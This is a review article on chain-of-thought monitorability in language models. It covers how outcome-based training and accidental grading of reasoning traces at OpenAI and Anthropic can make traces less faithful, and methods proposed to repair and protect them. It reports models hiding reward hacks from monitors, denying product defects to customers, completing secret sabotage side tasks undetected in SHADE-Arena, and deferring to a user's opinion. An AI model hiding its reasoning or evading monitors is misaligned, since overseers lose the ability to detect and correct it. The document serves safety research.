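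The traces failed in two ways. Among Qwen3-8B responses that gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that the model had ignored the hint in 40%, up from 6% before training. In Qwen3-4B, more traces mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with the model's own medical argument, much like the rationalisations Howe and Carroll found. Some of the shortened models also followed misleading hints more often, so a monitor had more cases to catch.

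### Traces that lose their purpose or their meaning

Training can also improve a model's answers while its trace becomes irrelevant to them. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks and cut off its traces at different points to see when it settled on an answer. The trace had less influence on the answer after training in 19 tasks, and very little influence after training in 18. Where the trace had little influence and a reader could also infer little about the answer from it, a model trained to answer without a trace did about as well. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that faithfulness also often fell during this kind of training in models that handle images as well as text.

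Nor does scoring only the answer keep the trace in ordinary language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove this mathematically. The reward depends on the probability that a model gives the right answer *y* to a prompt *x*, added up over every trace *z* it might write:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Two models can have the same total and write completely different traces, so reward can rise while traces drift arbitrarily far from human language. Training a model to imitate example texts limits this drift. In their experiments, answer-only training caused more drift than imitation when a task required abilities the model didn't already have, and separate training runs produced different quirks.

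Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest possible reward. The proof doesn't establish that developers must make the most advanced models perform worse to make them more monitorable, though they think the result suggests this. Their measure of drift covers answers as well as traces, and it rises when a model stops making mistakes that people sometimes make. A model that wrote perfectly readable traces and was almost never wrong could therefore have enormous drift. They accept that the answers alone can produce the drift in their proof, but reply that if a model solved problems people can't solve while still writing the mistaken reasoning that people would, its words would no longer mean what they seem to mean. But the model could instead write new reasoning that is correct and readable.

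### What leaving the trace unscored protects

When the reward does not depend on the trace, a model gets no extra reward for writing a trace that misleads a monitor. A drop in the monitor's alarms is therefore better evidence of good behaviour than it would be if training penalised alarms.

Even when its trace isn't scored, a model may not mention what the reward has taught it, and whether it does seems to depend heavily on how accurate the scoring is. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, the traces usually still revealed outside influences, but when Yan and Hewitt rewarded misbehaviour, the traces usually didn't reveal it. The comparison is rough, because the influences in the first study were in the prompt, where a model is likely to discuss them, while those in the second were only in the reward. Still, a developer who scores only answers can't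 rely on the traces to reveal flaws in the scoring and needs to look for them in other ways.

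## What happened when laboratories scored traces by accident

A developer can decide to score only answers and still score traces by mistake. Many training tasks have no fixed rule for checking an answer, so developers use a grader, a second language model that scores each attempt. If the training software sends the grader the whole attempt, including the trace, the trace can affect the score even if the grader's instructions mention only the answer.

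OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that some of its graders had seen traces in this way. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4, according to *AI News* (2026), a community post about the disclosure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, possibly only during part of its training. OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects when training scores a trace, then using it to scan earlier training runs. It hopes the system will also catch future mistakes.

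### OpenAI's checks for damage

OpenAI first compared scores from a grader that saw the traces with scores from one that didn't. Any two graders will sometimes disagree, so it also compared two graders that saw no traces and had slightly different prompts. The graders disagreed about as often in both comparisons, which suggests that seeing the traces made little difference to the rewards.

The smallest difference this check could detect depends on how often the two graders without traces disagreed. Redwood Research thinks 3% is plausible, in which case the traces could have changed another 1% of scores without anyone noticing. Scoring more attempts wouldn't solve this, because the 3% depends on how much the two prompts differ. A more useful figure would be the average change in reward when the grader saw the trace, measured over several prompts and compared with how much the reward varied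 anyway.

OpenAI also tracked the monitorability score described earlier during the stages of training that used the faulty grader. The score stayed fairly constant, so the grader probably did not cause a large loss of monitorability, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour the score covers. A small loss is harder to rule out, because the rest of the training might have raised the score while the grader lowered it.

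OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 Instant's training again to see whether the error had changed the score, and found that it hadn't. This is the strongest of the checks because the two versions should otherwise have had much the same training. OpenAI didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Finally, OpenAI ran experiments to find out how much scoring it takes to change a trace. The amounts it tried didn't noticeably change the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. In all but one experiment, the scoring affected more attempts than it had in any of the released models.

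From all this, OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability.

### What a weak push could still do

Redwood Research mostly agrees, and estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes 80% of the concern the accident added about releasing these models. The remaining concern is about effects the checks would miss.

Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote about wanting power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, and the grader marked it down only for this. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while still having it. The two kinds of grader would agree on the other 99.9% of attempts, and the monitorability score wouldn't change, because the traces would otherwise be the same. Redwood Research puts the chance that the models learned to leave out something of this kind at roughly 3%. OpenAI staff said they thought this particular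 scenario was unlikely, but couldn't share their reasons.

A push that affects so few attempts might still matter, because the training is so large. The review guesses that it might have involved ten trillion tokens. The number of tokens in the penalised attempts would then be

$$10^{13} \times 0.015 \times 0.001 = 1.5 \times 10^{8}$$

That is 15,000 attempts if each is 10,000 tokens long. The review gives the combined share as 1.5 in 10,000, but 0.1% of 1.5% is 1.5 in 100,000. Redwood Research argues that even this small share of the training could be more training than almost any published experiment has used to study how quickly scoring damages monitorability. The corrected share is ten times smaller than the one in the review, which weakens the argument.

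It also assumes that weak pressure adds up. If the trace accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in reward, training on a billion attempts should change the traces about as much as training on 100,000 attempts where the trace accounts for all of it. Simple training methods with small updates should work this way, though the laboratories probably know better whether their own methods do.

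OpenAI's deliberate experiments are the best evidence against this argument, since they involved more trace scoring than the accident and OpenAI found no change. But OpenAI measured properties like confidence, and a model's habit of mentioning its goals may change at a different rate. Redwood Research would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties closer to the ones Redwood is worried about.

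Even in the bad scenario, the traces would probably still help catch harmful actions, because a model that had learned not to talk about its goals would probably still reveal a damaging plan while carrying it out. But developers would lose an early sign that the model had such goals, and later models trained on its outputs might also learn not to talk about theirs.

The verdict also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The company updated its post to answer the reviewer's most important questions, but kept the scale of its reinforcement learning secret for commercial reasons. Redwood Research considers the post very reasonable if the missing facts are favourable, but "absolutely not convincing" if OpenAI chose its evidence to reassure people.

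### Anthropic's repeated accidents

Anthropic had already reported similar mistakes. In December 2025, it added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). Two months later, in the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the reward depend on traces in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes came mostly late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse.

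Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) described a much larger error. In about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, the code that calculated the reward had access to the trace. These episodes were in computer use, office work and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

In August, Anthropic published new estimates, which thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes and describes as lower bounds.

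| Model | Share of episodes first reported | August 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | – | 2.7% |

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is at least 20 times the February figure, which covered only the first error. The Mythos Preview estimate is lower than before, perhaps because it counts only the episodes that Anthropic later trained on. Anthropic said it had believed almost all the leaks were gone, but then found more. It now aims to keep exposure below 0.1%, according to Webull.

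The largest of these errors should have been easy to find. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that somebody could have read 100 random examples of what the reward code received. If 8% of them contained traces, the chance of seeing at least one would be

$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%$$

For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the same check would succeed only about 1% of the time.

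The post also describes an earlier case, in which Opus 4's traces were exposed to training pressure because Anthropic hadn't been clear internally about whether it wanted to avoid this. By contrast, it applauds OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure, a conclusion based partly on how willing OpenAI's models seemed to be to write about misbehaving. OpenAI's disclosure came soon afterwards, so candid traces evidently weren't enough to show that no grader had read them.

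### Signs of damage in Claude's traces

Anthropic's models show changes that accidental scoring might explain. In a test called SHADE-Arena, an agent has to complete a long ordinary task and a harmful side task without looking suspicious to a weaker monitor. Anthropic reported in February that Opus 4.6 referred to the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, down from 74% for Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview later completed the side task undetected in about 3.8% of runs with long traces, up from about 0% for earlier models.

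In April, Anthropic said it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. By August, according to thezvi's summary of the later report, it believed that the exposure had substantially damaged the model's monitorability, though it saw no evidence that the traces had become less faithful. The SHADE-Arena result is consistent with this but doesn't establish the cause. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than Opus 4.6, and a more capable model may be better at hiding a side task whether or not graders saw its traces.

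Open mentions fell more with Opus 4.6, even though it had far less exposure. Unless the 0.2% estimate is much too low, or those few episodes were unusually influential, something else probably contributed. Anthropic suggested two other causes. Early in training, Opus 4.6 had learned from the reasoning of older Claude models, and some of those models' ancestors had incentives to keep harmful content out of their traces. Opus 4.6 also sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in its answers, where training could score it.

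Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Redwood Research post about Anthropic's accidents, guesses that this second route matters more than the accidents. He says in an appendix to the post that Anthropic's models reveal significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, largely because they don't sharply separate thinking from answering, so pressure on the answers also shapes the traces. If he is right, Anthropic could prevent every accident and still have much of the problem.

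### The same weaknesses as a think-aloud study

OpenAI's finding of no clear damage resembles the many experiments in which thinking aloud made no measurable difference. The amount of exposure is easier to state in those experiments, because people in the talking group talk throughout the task. A figure like 1.5% measures how often a grader saw a trace, but the damage would also depend on how much the trace changed the score and on the total number of attempts. Timing may matter too. Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's error of under 0.01% could have affected behaviour even though it was small, especially because it came near the end of training.

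The amount of scoring may not explain why laboratories saw no visible damage at 1.5% and apparent damage at 5% to 8%. The two companies trained different models and used different tests, and Opus 4.6 doesn't fit the pattern.

Small think-aloud experiments can miss modest effects, and small effects on rare behaviour are even harder to detect. Suppose the accident halved the rate at which the hypothetical model mentions wanting power, from 0.1% of traces to 0.05%. An evaluator would need about 47,000 traces from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and would probably miss it with only a few thousand.

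A large enough test can also measure the wrong thing, just as people can solve problems differently when they talk aloud and still get the same scores. To check for hidden codes in Opus 4.6's reasoning, Anthropic retrained the base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, with either the original traces or paraphrased ones. The two versions did about equally well on a mathematics competition, so the exact wording probably carried no secret information that the model needed. But a model that left its motives out of its traces would pass this test just as easily.

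The hardest thing to replace is a copy of the same model trained without the error. Psychologists have no equivalent, since a person can't do a task for the first time both aloud and in silence, so they compare randomly assigned groups. Developers could do better by going back to the same starting point and training again without the error. OpenAI's rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant came close, but repeating the training of a leading model is expensive. One repetition also may not be enough, since chance alone made Zhou and Tao's runs end very differently.

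Without a rerun, Anthropic could still compare the same model's traces across different kinds of task. The error in Mythos Preview's training affected only computer use, office work and some science tasks, and a reader commenting on the Redwood Research post asked whether the model controls its traces differently on software engineering. If its traces were less open only on the affected kinds of task, and earlier models showed no such gap, that would be fairly good evidence that the scoring was responsible. Finding no gap would be harder to interpret, because a habit learned in office work could have spread to the unaffected tasks.

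## Whether models can be trained to report more of their reasoning

If scoring a trace can make it less informative, a different scoring method might have the opposite effect. A developer could reward a trace whenever a monitor that reads it reaches the right verdict. But this requires someone to know the right verdict, and the training covers only the behaviour that the monitor checks for.

Rewarding a model for an obvious sign of openness can backfire. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-14B for admitting that a user's hint had changed its answer. Across four reasoning tests, admissions rose by about 13 percentage points and accuracy fell by about 5. The model's answers also became less sensitive to mistakes inserted into its reasoning traces, so the traces probably influenced the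 answers less.

Other rewards aren't tied to admitting any particular thing, but they still put direct pressure on the reasoning trace, unlike reward description training, which leaves the trace unscored.

### Traces that predict the output

Anwar and colleagues reward mutual information, which measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the model's output. For a prompt *x*, a trace *z* and an output *o*, it is the average of a logarithm:

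$$I(O;Z\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(o\mid x,z)}{p(o\mid x)}\right]$$

The top of the fraction is the probability of the output given the prompt and the trace, and the bottom is its probability given the prompt alone. Suppose a model cheats on half its attempts at an exercise. If its traces look the same either way, reading one leaves the probability of cheating at a half, so the fraction is 1 and the mutual information is 0 bits. If the trace always shows whether the model will cheat, the fraction is 1/0.5 = 2 and the mutual information is 1 bit.

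This measure does not depend on what the words mean. A model that described cheating before every honest program, and honest work before every hack, would also score 1 bit. A model that always cheated would score 0 on this question even if it said so every time, because there would be no uncertainty to remove.

In training, the reward for attempt *i* compares its own trace with all *n* traces written for the same prompt:

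$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln p(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\ln\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}p(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right]$$

Here |*o*<sub>i</sub>| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose there are eight attempts, and one program has a probability of 0.4 after its own trace and 0.05 after each of the other seven. The average is about 0.094, so the bracket is ln(0.4/0.094), or about 1.45. If the program were equally likely after all eight traces, the reward would be 0.

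Bakker and Anwar made two changes to this method in October 2026. They gave every trace in the most informative quarter the same reward, so training concentrates on the rest. They also added a penalty that limits changes in the output that follows a given trace. Without it, a model could earn reward by inventing a private code, such as using "let me check" to mean that a hack will follow.

Even a readable trace can lack the information a monitor needs. Anwar and colleagues prove that the mutual information between a trace and the output is the sum of two parts: what the trace reveals about the behaviour being monitored, and what it reveals about everything else in the output. For example, a trace could reveal every variable name in a program but nothing about whether the program cheats.

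### Restoring damaged traces

Anwar and colleagues first added this reward to the experiments described earlier, in which penalties from a monitor had taught models to hide their hacks. With the new reward, the model stopped hacking in the programming exercise and never started in the mathematics one. In both, the monitor ended up about as accurate as when the reward used the correct verdicts. When the task was translating theorems into Lean, hacking fell but didn't disappear, and mutual information rose but the monitor's accuracy didn't.

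Bakker and Anwar then tried to repair a model that had already learned to hide its hacks. They trained it on the new reward without scoring its programs or using a monitor.

| | Before repair | After repair | After repair without the penalty on changed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that were hacks | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Hacks the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
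| Other attempts it flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

The repair helped a great deal, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks. Without the penalty, the model often wrote incorrect programs instead of hacks.

A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, had learned to deny product defects to customers. It had also read documents about a monitor that looks for such denials, and its traces had become evasive. In a typical trace, the model reasoned that no public advisory existed, so the answer was "no". After the repair, denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, though the result varied widely between runs. The monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. The increase was about as large in scenarios that produced denials both before and after the repair, so it wasn't only due to a change in which cases remained.

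The third kind of damage came from training a model to write shorter traces. Another model rated the traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability, and the average rating on a set of hard science questions had dropped from 3.79 to 3.48. The repair recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. Accuracy, which had fallen from 50.4% to 44.3% when the traces were shortened, rose to 46.6%.

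### Models with nothing to repair

On undamaged models, rated quality improved very little and accuracy barely changed. On the science questions, the rating rose from 3.79 to 3.84, while the typical trace grew from 881 to 1,269 tokens. There was little room for improvement on this scale, and a longer trace is more likely to include whatever the rater is looking for.

Bakker and Anwar got a better result when they tested whether a monitor could read part of a trace and predict whether the model would go on to give an unsafe answer. They used three sets of harmful requests and two monitors. After training, balanced accuracy, the average of the monitor's accuracy on safe and unsafe answers, rose by 3 to 11 points. On one set, both monitors improved by about 5 points even though the share of unsafe answers hardly changed (21.9% before training, 22.8% after). On the other two sets, the model also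 became safer.

Bakker and Anwar also checked whether the traces had more influence on the answers after training. On ethical questions with a cue pointing to one answer, 32% of traces contained a passage that clearly changed the probability of the model's final answer, up from 24%. But the traces had more than doubled in length, and such passages made up a smaller share of their text. Bakker and Anwar had chosen when to stop training after seeing that further training made the traces even longer.

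### Traces that other models can use

Sivakumaran and colleagues' main method, REMUL, rewards a reasoning trace if other models can follow it. They cut each trace off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length, and three other models continue from each point without seeing the answer. The reward is the number of continuations, out of nine, that reach the original model's answer. That answer doesn't have to be right, so a simple mistake that every continuation repeats gets the same reward as a sound argument.

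This reward alone made Qwen3-14B admit to using hints 4.1 percentage points more often and lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points. When the same reward included a three-point bonus for a correct answer, both figures fell below those of the untrained model. Training on correct answers separately, without training on the words of the trace, worked better. Admissions then rose by 2.5 percentage points and accuracy by 1.8. Results for a second model were similar, but the gains are small. One of the four tests had only 120 questions, so its improvement of 2.6 percentage points is about three answers at most. However, admissions rose on all four tests in both models.

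A model could game this reward by stating its answer at the start of the trace. That doesn't seem to have happened much, because on three of the four tests the trained model needed more of its trace to answer correctly than it did before training.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward traces that help an observer predict the model's answer to an altered question. For example, a model might get a question with a note that a professor favours one option. A second model reads the trace and answer, then predicts the first model's answer without the note. A good trace reports the note's influence if and only if the note changed the answer. If a trace fails, the model rewrites it to state the note's influence explicitly, and training favours the new version.

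On one set of logic questions, the observer caught 87% of influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The model's accuracy usually fell by only 1 or 2 points. Training also worked much better than instructions. Even when Hase and Potts described the test to a model and asked it to write traces that would pass, it scored 25 points lower than it did after training.

The gains depended heavily on the kind of alteration. When the altered question was a related one, such as asking for the least instead of the most, predictions improved by about 2 points at best. In two of four datasets, that improvement came from more predictable answers, not from the traces. Training on one kind of alteration didn't help with the other. It also did little for notes that argue against an option, where the observer's score rose from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for notes that argue for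 one. Training a model on the influences a developer can think of may therefore not lead it to report others.

### Consistent traces and shortcuts

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* describes a case in which a reward for consistency went wrong. Training models to answer questions about pictures correctly had made their traces less consistent with their answers, so the researchers rewarded an answer only when it was right and the trace supported it. This kept the traces and answers consistent.

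To teach the model to resist misleading text, the researchers also added a caption or an opening line of reasoning in up to 40% of cases. This text was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that the model would learn to check it against the picture. When they combined this with the consistency reward, the model learned to follow the helpful text instead of checking it. For example, if a correct caption says that a car faces left, the model can repeat it and answer "left". Its trace and answer then agree and the answer is right, even though the model may never have used the picture.

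This doesn't show that every reward for consistency will fail, because easy examples let the model earn this one through a shortcut and results varied greatly between runs. But the reward checked only that the answer was right and that the trace supported it, and a shortcut can pass both checks.

### Earning the reward without revealing anything

A model might learn to satisfy any of these rewards while leaving out important parts of its reasoning. If the reward is mutual information, the simplest way to do this is to copy the answer into the trace. Anwar and colleagues reply that copying gains little reward when the model gives the same answer every time, because its other traces predict that answer equally well. They also point out that a model usually hasn't settled on its whole output while it is still writing the trace.

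To test whether models would game the reward, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with prompts that described the grader. The share of traces containing the answer at least twice was 3.8% under an ordinary prompt, 55.1% when the prompt mentioned that predictable answers earn reward, and 26.0% when it explained the reward formula and how to exploit it. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of traces, and the researchers conclude that current models generally don't game the reward.

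That conclusion seems too generous. The judge looked for signs of intent, but training can reinforce copying without intent. The estimated mutual information was also about a quarter higher under the first of these prompts than under the ordinary one. Anwar and colleagues consider the difference unimportant, and the traces did remain readable and fairly complete, but the model still used an easy way to look more predictable once the prompt pointed towards it.

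Private codes are harder to rule out. Bakker and Anwar's penalty discourages new codes, but it compares the trained model with the starting model, so it doesn't protect against a code the starting model already used. They also found that the repair didn't meaningfully increase a model's ability to control its trace when instructed to, an ability that could help it hide things.

A forum post, *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, makes a broader objection to repairing traces with extra training. (Neuralese is reasoning in internal states instead of words.) Tests of monitorability cover a few behaviours that researchers already know to look for, while an ordinary trace can also reveal things nobody thought to test. A repair could therefore restore the test scores without making the trace reveal those other things again. Bakker and Anwar's method partly answers this objection, because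 its reward doesn't single out any behaviour. But they could judge its success only on behaviours they had chosen to measure, and they accept that it still needs testing on failures that arise naturally in stronger models.

### A fuller report or different reasoning

A trace can become more informative because the model reports the same reasoning more fully or because it reasons differently. Bakker and Anwar call these revelation and replacement. The same distinction applies to directed verbalization in people. When the pupils explained a text about the heart to themselves, some of what they said came from new inferences that explaining had led them to make.

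Researchers can give one model's reasoning traces to another, which they can't do with people's thoughts. Bakker and Anwar gave the repaired programming model's traces to the original model, which then wrote correct programs 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% after its own traces. The repaired model wrote correct programs 48.2% of the time after its own traces, but only 10.8% after the original model's. Most of the improvement in its programs therefore came from different reasoning.

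Hase and Potts have better evidence that training revealed reasoning the model was already doing. An observer who saw only the answers predicted about as well before training as after it, so the improvement on questions with notes came from the traces. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut when their husband was saving it, and says they think it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed because the offence was minor. Afterwards, it argued that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. The influence it now reports is real, since it answers differently without the user's opinion. But working out its own view and then deferring to the user may be a new routine learned from the rewritten traces.

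REMUL's traces also became tidier, with phrases like "Wait" falling from about 4.2 to 3.8 per trace. Ericsson and Simon claimed something similar about people, that they choose more orderly methods when they have to explain themselves. The change helps a developer who mainly wants a model that others can follow, but it may not help one who wants to know why the original model hacked, because the new traces may describe reasoning that the original model never did.

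## How laboratories can limit the pressure on traces

Training a model to write more informative traces is still experimental, and it also puts pressure on the trace. A more cautious developer can try to keep training from putting any pressure on the trace, or at least detect when it does. There are several ways to do this, and each has drawbacks.

### Graders that see only answers

The simplest way to limit this pressure is to delete the trace before an attempt reaches the grader. The grader then can't reward the model for what the trace says, but the indirect pressure described earlier remains.

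A grader that sees only the answer loses evidence. Suppose a model answers a hard biology question correctly, but its trace shows that it copied the answer from a leaked file. A grader that saw the trace could withhold the reward, but one that sees only the answer will give full reward. Korbak and colleagues add that supervising the reasoning could help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate.

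The rule also depends on software that enforces it, as the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. An automatic scan like OpenAI's, which Redwood Research describes, can look at far more episodes than a person could. If a share *p* of episodes exposes the trace, the number of random episodes needed for a 99% chance of finding at least one is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For an exposure of 0.1%, the level Anthropic aims to stay below, that is about 4,600 episodes. For 0.01%, it is about 46,000.

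Automatic checks take engineering work, and a developer who finds an error late may have to choose between repeating expensive training and accepting the damage. The checks also have to recognise traces. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote reasoning-like text in its answers, and a program that looks only for the markers around a trace would miss this text.

### Monitors that training never uses

A developer can keep at least one monitor out of the reward and use it only to evaluate the model. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for fooling that monitor, so the monitor's verdicts remain more trustworthy.

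The drawback is that the developer may have to refrain from using its best monitor's detections to penalise misbehaviour in training. Keeping a monitor out of training also doesn't fully protect it. When Wong and colleagues' model learned to evade one monitor, others not used in training also became less accurate. A reserved monitor is therefore more useful if it works differently from the training monitor, for example by checking actions rather than text.

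Developers can also undo the separation by accident. If they train 20 versions of a model and keep the one that sets off the fewest alarms, they have selected for a low alarm rate even though it was never part of the reward.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. They can measure monitorability at each one and, as Korbak and colleagues suggest, go back to an earlier checkpoint if it falls. Going back works even when nobody knows what caused the fall.

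The measurements have become easier to make. OpenAI's test suite has 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. OpenAI has published data and code so that other developers can use the suite, although some tests rely on private data. It also added results for older models, back to o3, to their system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release, so developers can compare new scores with earlier ones.

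Returning to an earlier checkpoint means losing whatever the model has learned since. For GPT-6 Astra that loss could be large, because OpenAI found that the model's control over its trace rose especially during reinforcement learning, the stage that also teaches it to reason well. If monitorability already fell during pretraining, there may be no good checkpoint to return to.

A model could also score well on ordinary monitorability tests and still be hard to monitor later. When OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable on impossible coding tasks, a monitor caught fewer of its hacks. The same instruction did not have this effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary tests may therefore overstate how much a monitor could learn from Astra's traces if Astra had a reason to hide something.

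### Summaries for users

If users read raw traces, an offensive or alarming sentence can become a legal or public relations problem for the company, and the easiest remedy is to train the model to write nicer traces. Korbak and colleagues warn that making traces visible could backfire in this way, though it would also let users report problems. They don't recommend for or against showing traces to users.

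A company can avoid this by having another model summarise the trace. It can then train the summariser to be polite without training the reasoning. Davies and Bearman give two more reasons for keeping raw traces private. Competitors can train their own models on them, and the traces sometimes contain dangerous information missing from the final answer.

Replacing traces with summaries mostly hurts outsiders. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* notes that they have few tools for checking a summary against the original, and argues that businesses using AI in critical applications should get full traces. Summaries may also be missing, as up to 80% were when AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks. Such gaps could defeat any monitor that depends on summaries.

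### What the companies say they do

In 2025, OpenAI's *Chain of thought monitoring* recommended against strong pressure on traces. After its graders received traces by accident, OpenAI wrote that "we still aim to avoid grading model CoTs [chains of thought]" during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's traces.

OpenAI comes closer to a commitment in the Astra system card, writing that it won't accept further degradation of monitoring "beyond a limit, without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization". Past that limit, it would need another way to show that the model behaves well in situations it wasn't trained on. The card doesn't give the limit, though OpenAI promised to share more in the following months.

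Anthropic's stated aims go beyond its 0.1% target for exposure. In an October statement quoted by Davies and Bearman, Anthropic said it would "generally seek" to tell outside evaluators about a model's architecture when this is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned that such information could easily leak.

Google DeepMind's safety team takes a more flexible approach. Shah and Farquhar's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* describes a "tentative industry consensus" that traces are worth preserving. But the team has also developed a framework for deciding when developers can safely optimise a trace without making it much harder to read. If traces stop being useful, the team expects to rely next on AI control, which means safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to cause harm. According to Davies and Bearman, the company says it may give outsiders raw traces when a specific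 safety question justifies it.

These statements are useful, but the words "aim to", "generally seek" and "may" leave each company free to decide otherwise. OpenAI's limit can't constrain the company much until outsiders know where that limit is.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all of Astra's tool use by customers, at "significant compute cost", as it already did internally. The monitors read both the traces and the actions, so a decline in what the traces reveal matters less when the actions themselves look suspicious, though the monitoring doesn't reduce the pressure on traces.

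### Five things to disclose

Davies and Bearman want every leading developer to report the same five indicators, one for each condition that trace monitoring depends on. The trace must exist and be necessary for hard tasks, people must be able to read it, it must reflect the model's reasoning, a monitor must catch harm, and the trace must show something that the model's actions alone don't.

| Indicator | What a developer would disclose | Grade for all three companies |
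|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw traces and relevant design details, to qualified outsiders | Partial |
| Naturalness | Average readability on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several tests, before and after post-training | Partial |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better monitors do with the trace than with actions alone | Full |

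The grades come from their audit of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. Faithfulness needs several tests because a trace can mislead in different ways, and a test that catches one can miss the others. The trace might justify an answer the model had already chosen, act as filler while the actual reasoning happens inside the network, or carry a hidden code.

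Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the full set is feasible, because each indicator has been reported by at least one company. But by their own grades, uplift is the only indicator that any company reports in full. Companies also use different tasks and measures for uplift, so a reader can't easily tell whose traces help monitors most.

Davies and Bearman specify what to report but deliberately leave the choice of test open, so that developers can adopt better tests and will find it harder to train for a particular one. But a developer can then pick a test on which its model looks good. Davies and Bearman recommend that evaluators with deeper access, perhaps working inside the companies, repeat the audit.

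The five indicators also leave out optimization pressure on the trace. Davies and Bearman scored 21 candidate indicators from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including how informative each would be and whether outsiders could verify it. Optimization pressure scored 5 for informativeness but 1 for verifiability, and 12 out of 25 overall. They also think companies would be reluctant to reveal so much about their training.

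That seems too pessimistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures in 2026 for how much training had exposed traces to graders. Outsiders couldn't check those figures, but Redwood Research still used them to find weaknesses in OpenAI's reasoning. A developer could include this figure in every system card, even when it is zero.

### Reporting to the EU

System cards are written for the public, and nobody has to act on them. In the European Union, some of this information also goes to a regulator. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the EU's code of practice turns this request into a filing to the AI Office.

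Developers of general-purpose models can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, covering the severe risks the model could pose, how the developer assessed them and what safeguards it uses. A developer that counts trace monitoring among its safeguards should therefore explain how well the monitoring works.

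Reporting to a regulator has an advantage over publishing a system card, because the regulator can ask follow-up questions. But requiring laboratories to report monitorability doesn't set a minimum standard for it. Unless the AI Office also asks for particular tests, the results it receives may be as hard to compare as the ones in the audit.

### The dispute over Astra's release

The release of Astra shows the limits of disclosure without a threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the model's traces were substantially less useful to monitors, and it released the model the same day. Davies and Bearman note that the disclosure drew heavy scrutiny, including from a US senator, and conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. This is unsurprising, since outsiders could criticise the decision only after OpenAI had made it.

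OpenAI's defence rests mainly on Astra's behaviour. It considers alignment the main protection against harm and monitoring an extra layer, and in its tests, Astra respected safety restrictions more often than Sol. Most of the worrying results came from experiments in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitors. Much severe misbehaviour is also obvious from the model's actions alone. In one test, Astra had to secretly sabotage OpenAI's own systems while doing ordinary programming, and a specialised monitor that saw everything it did almost always caught it.

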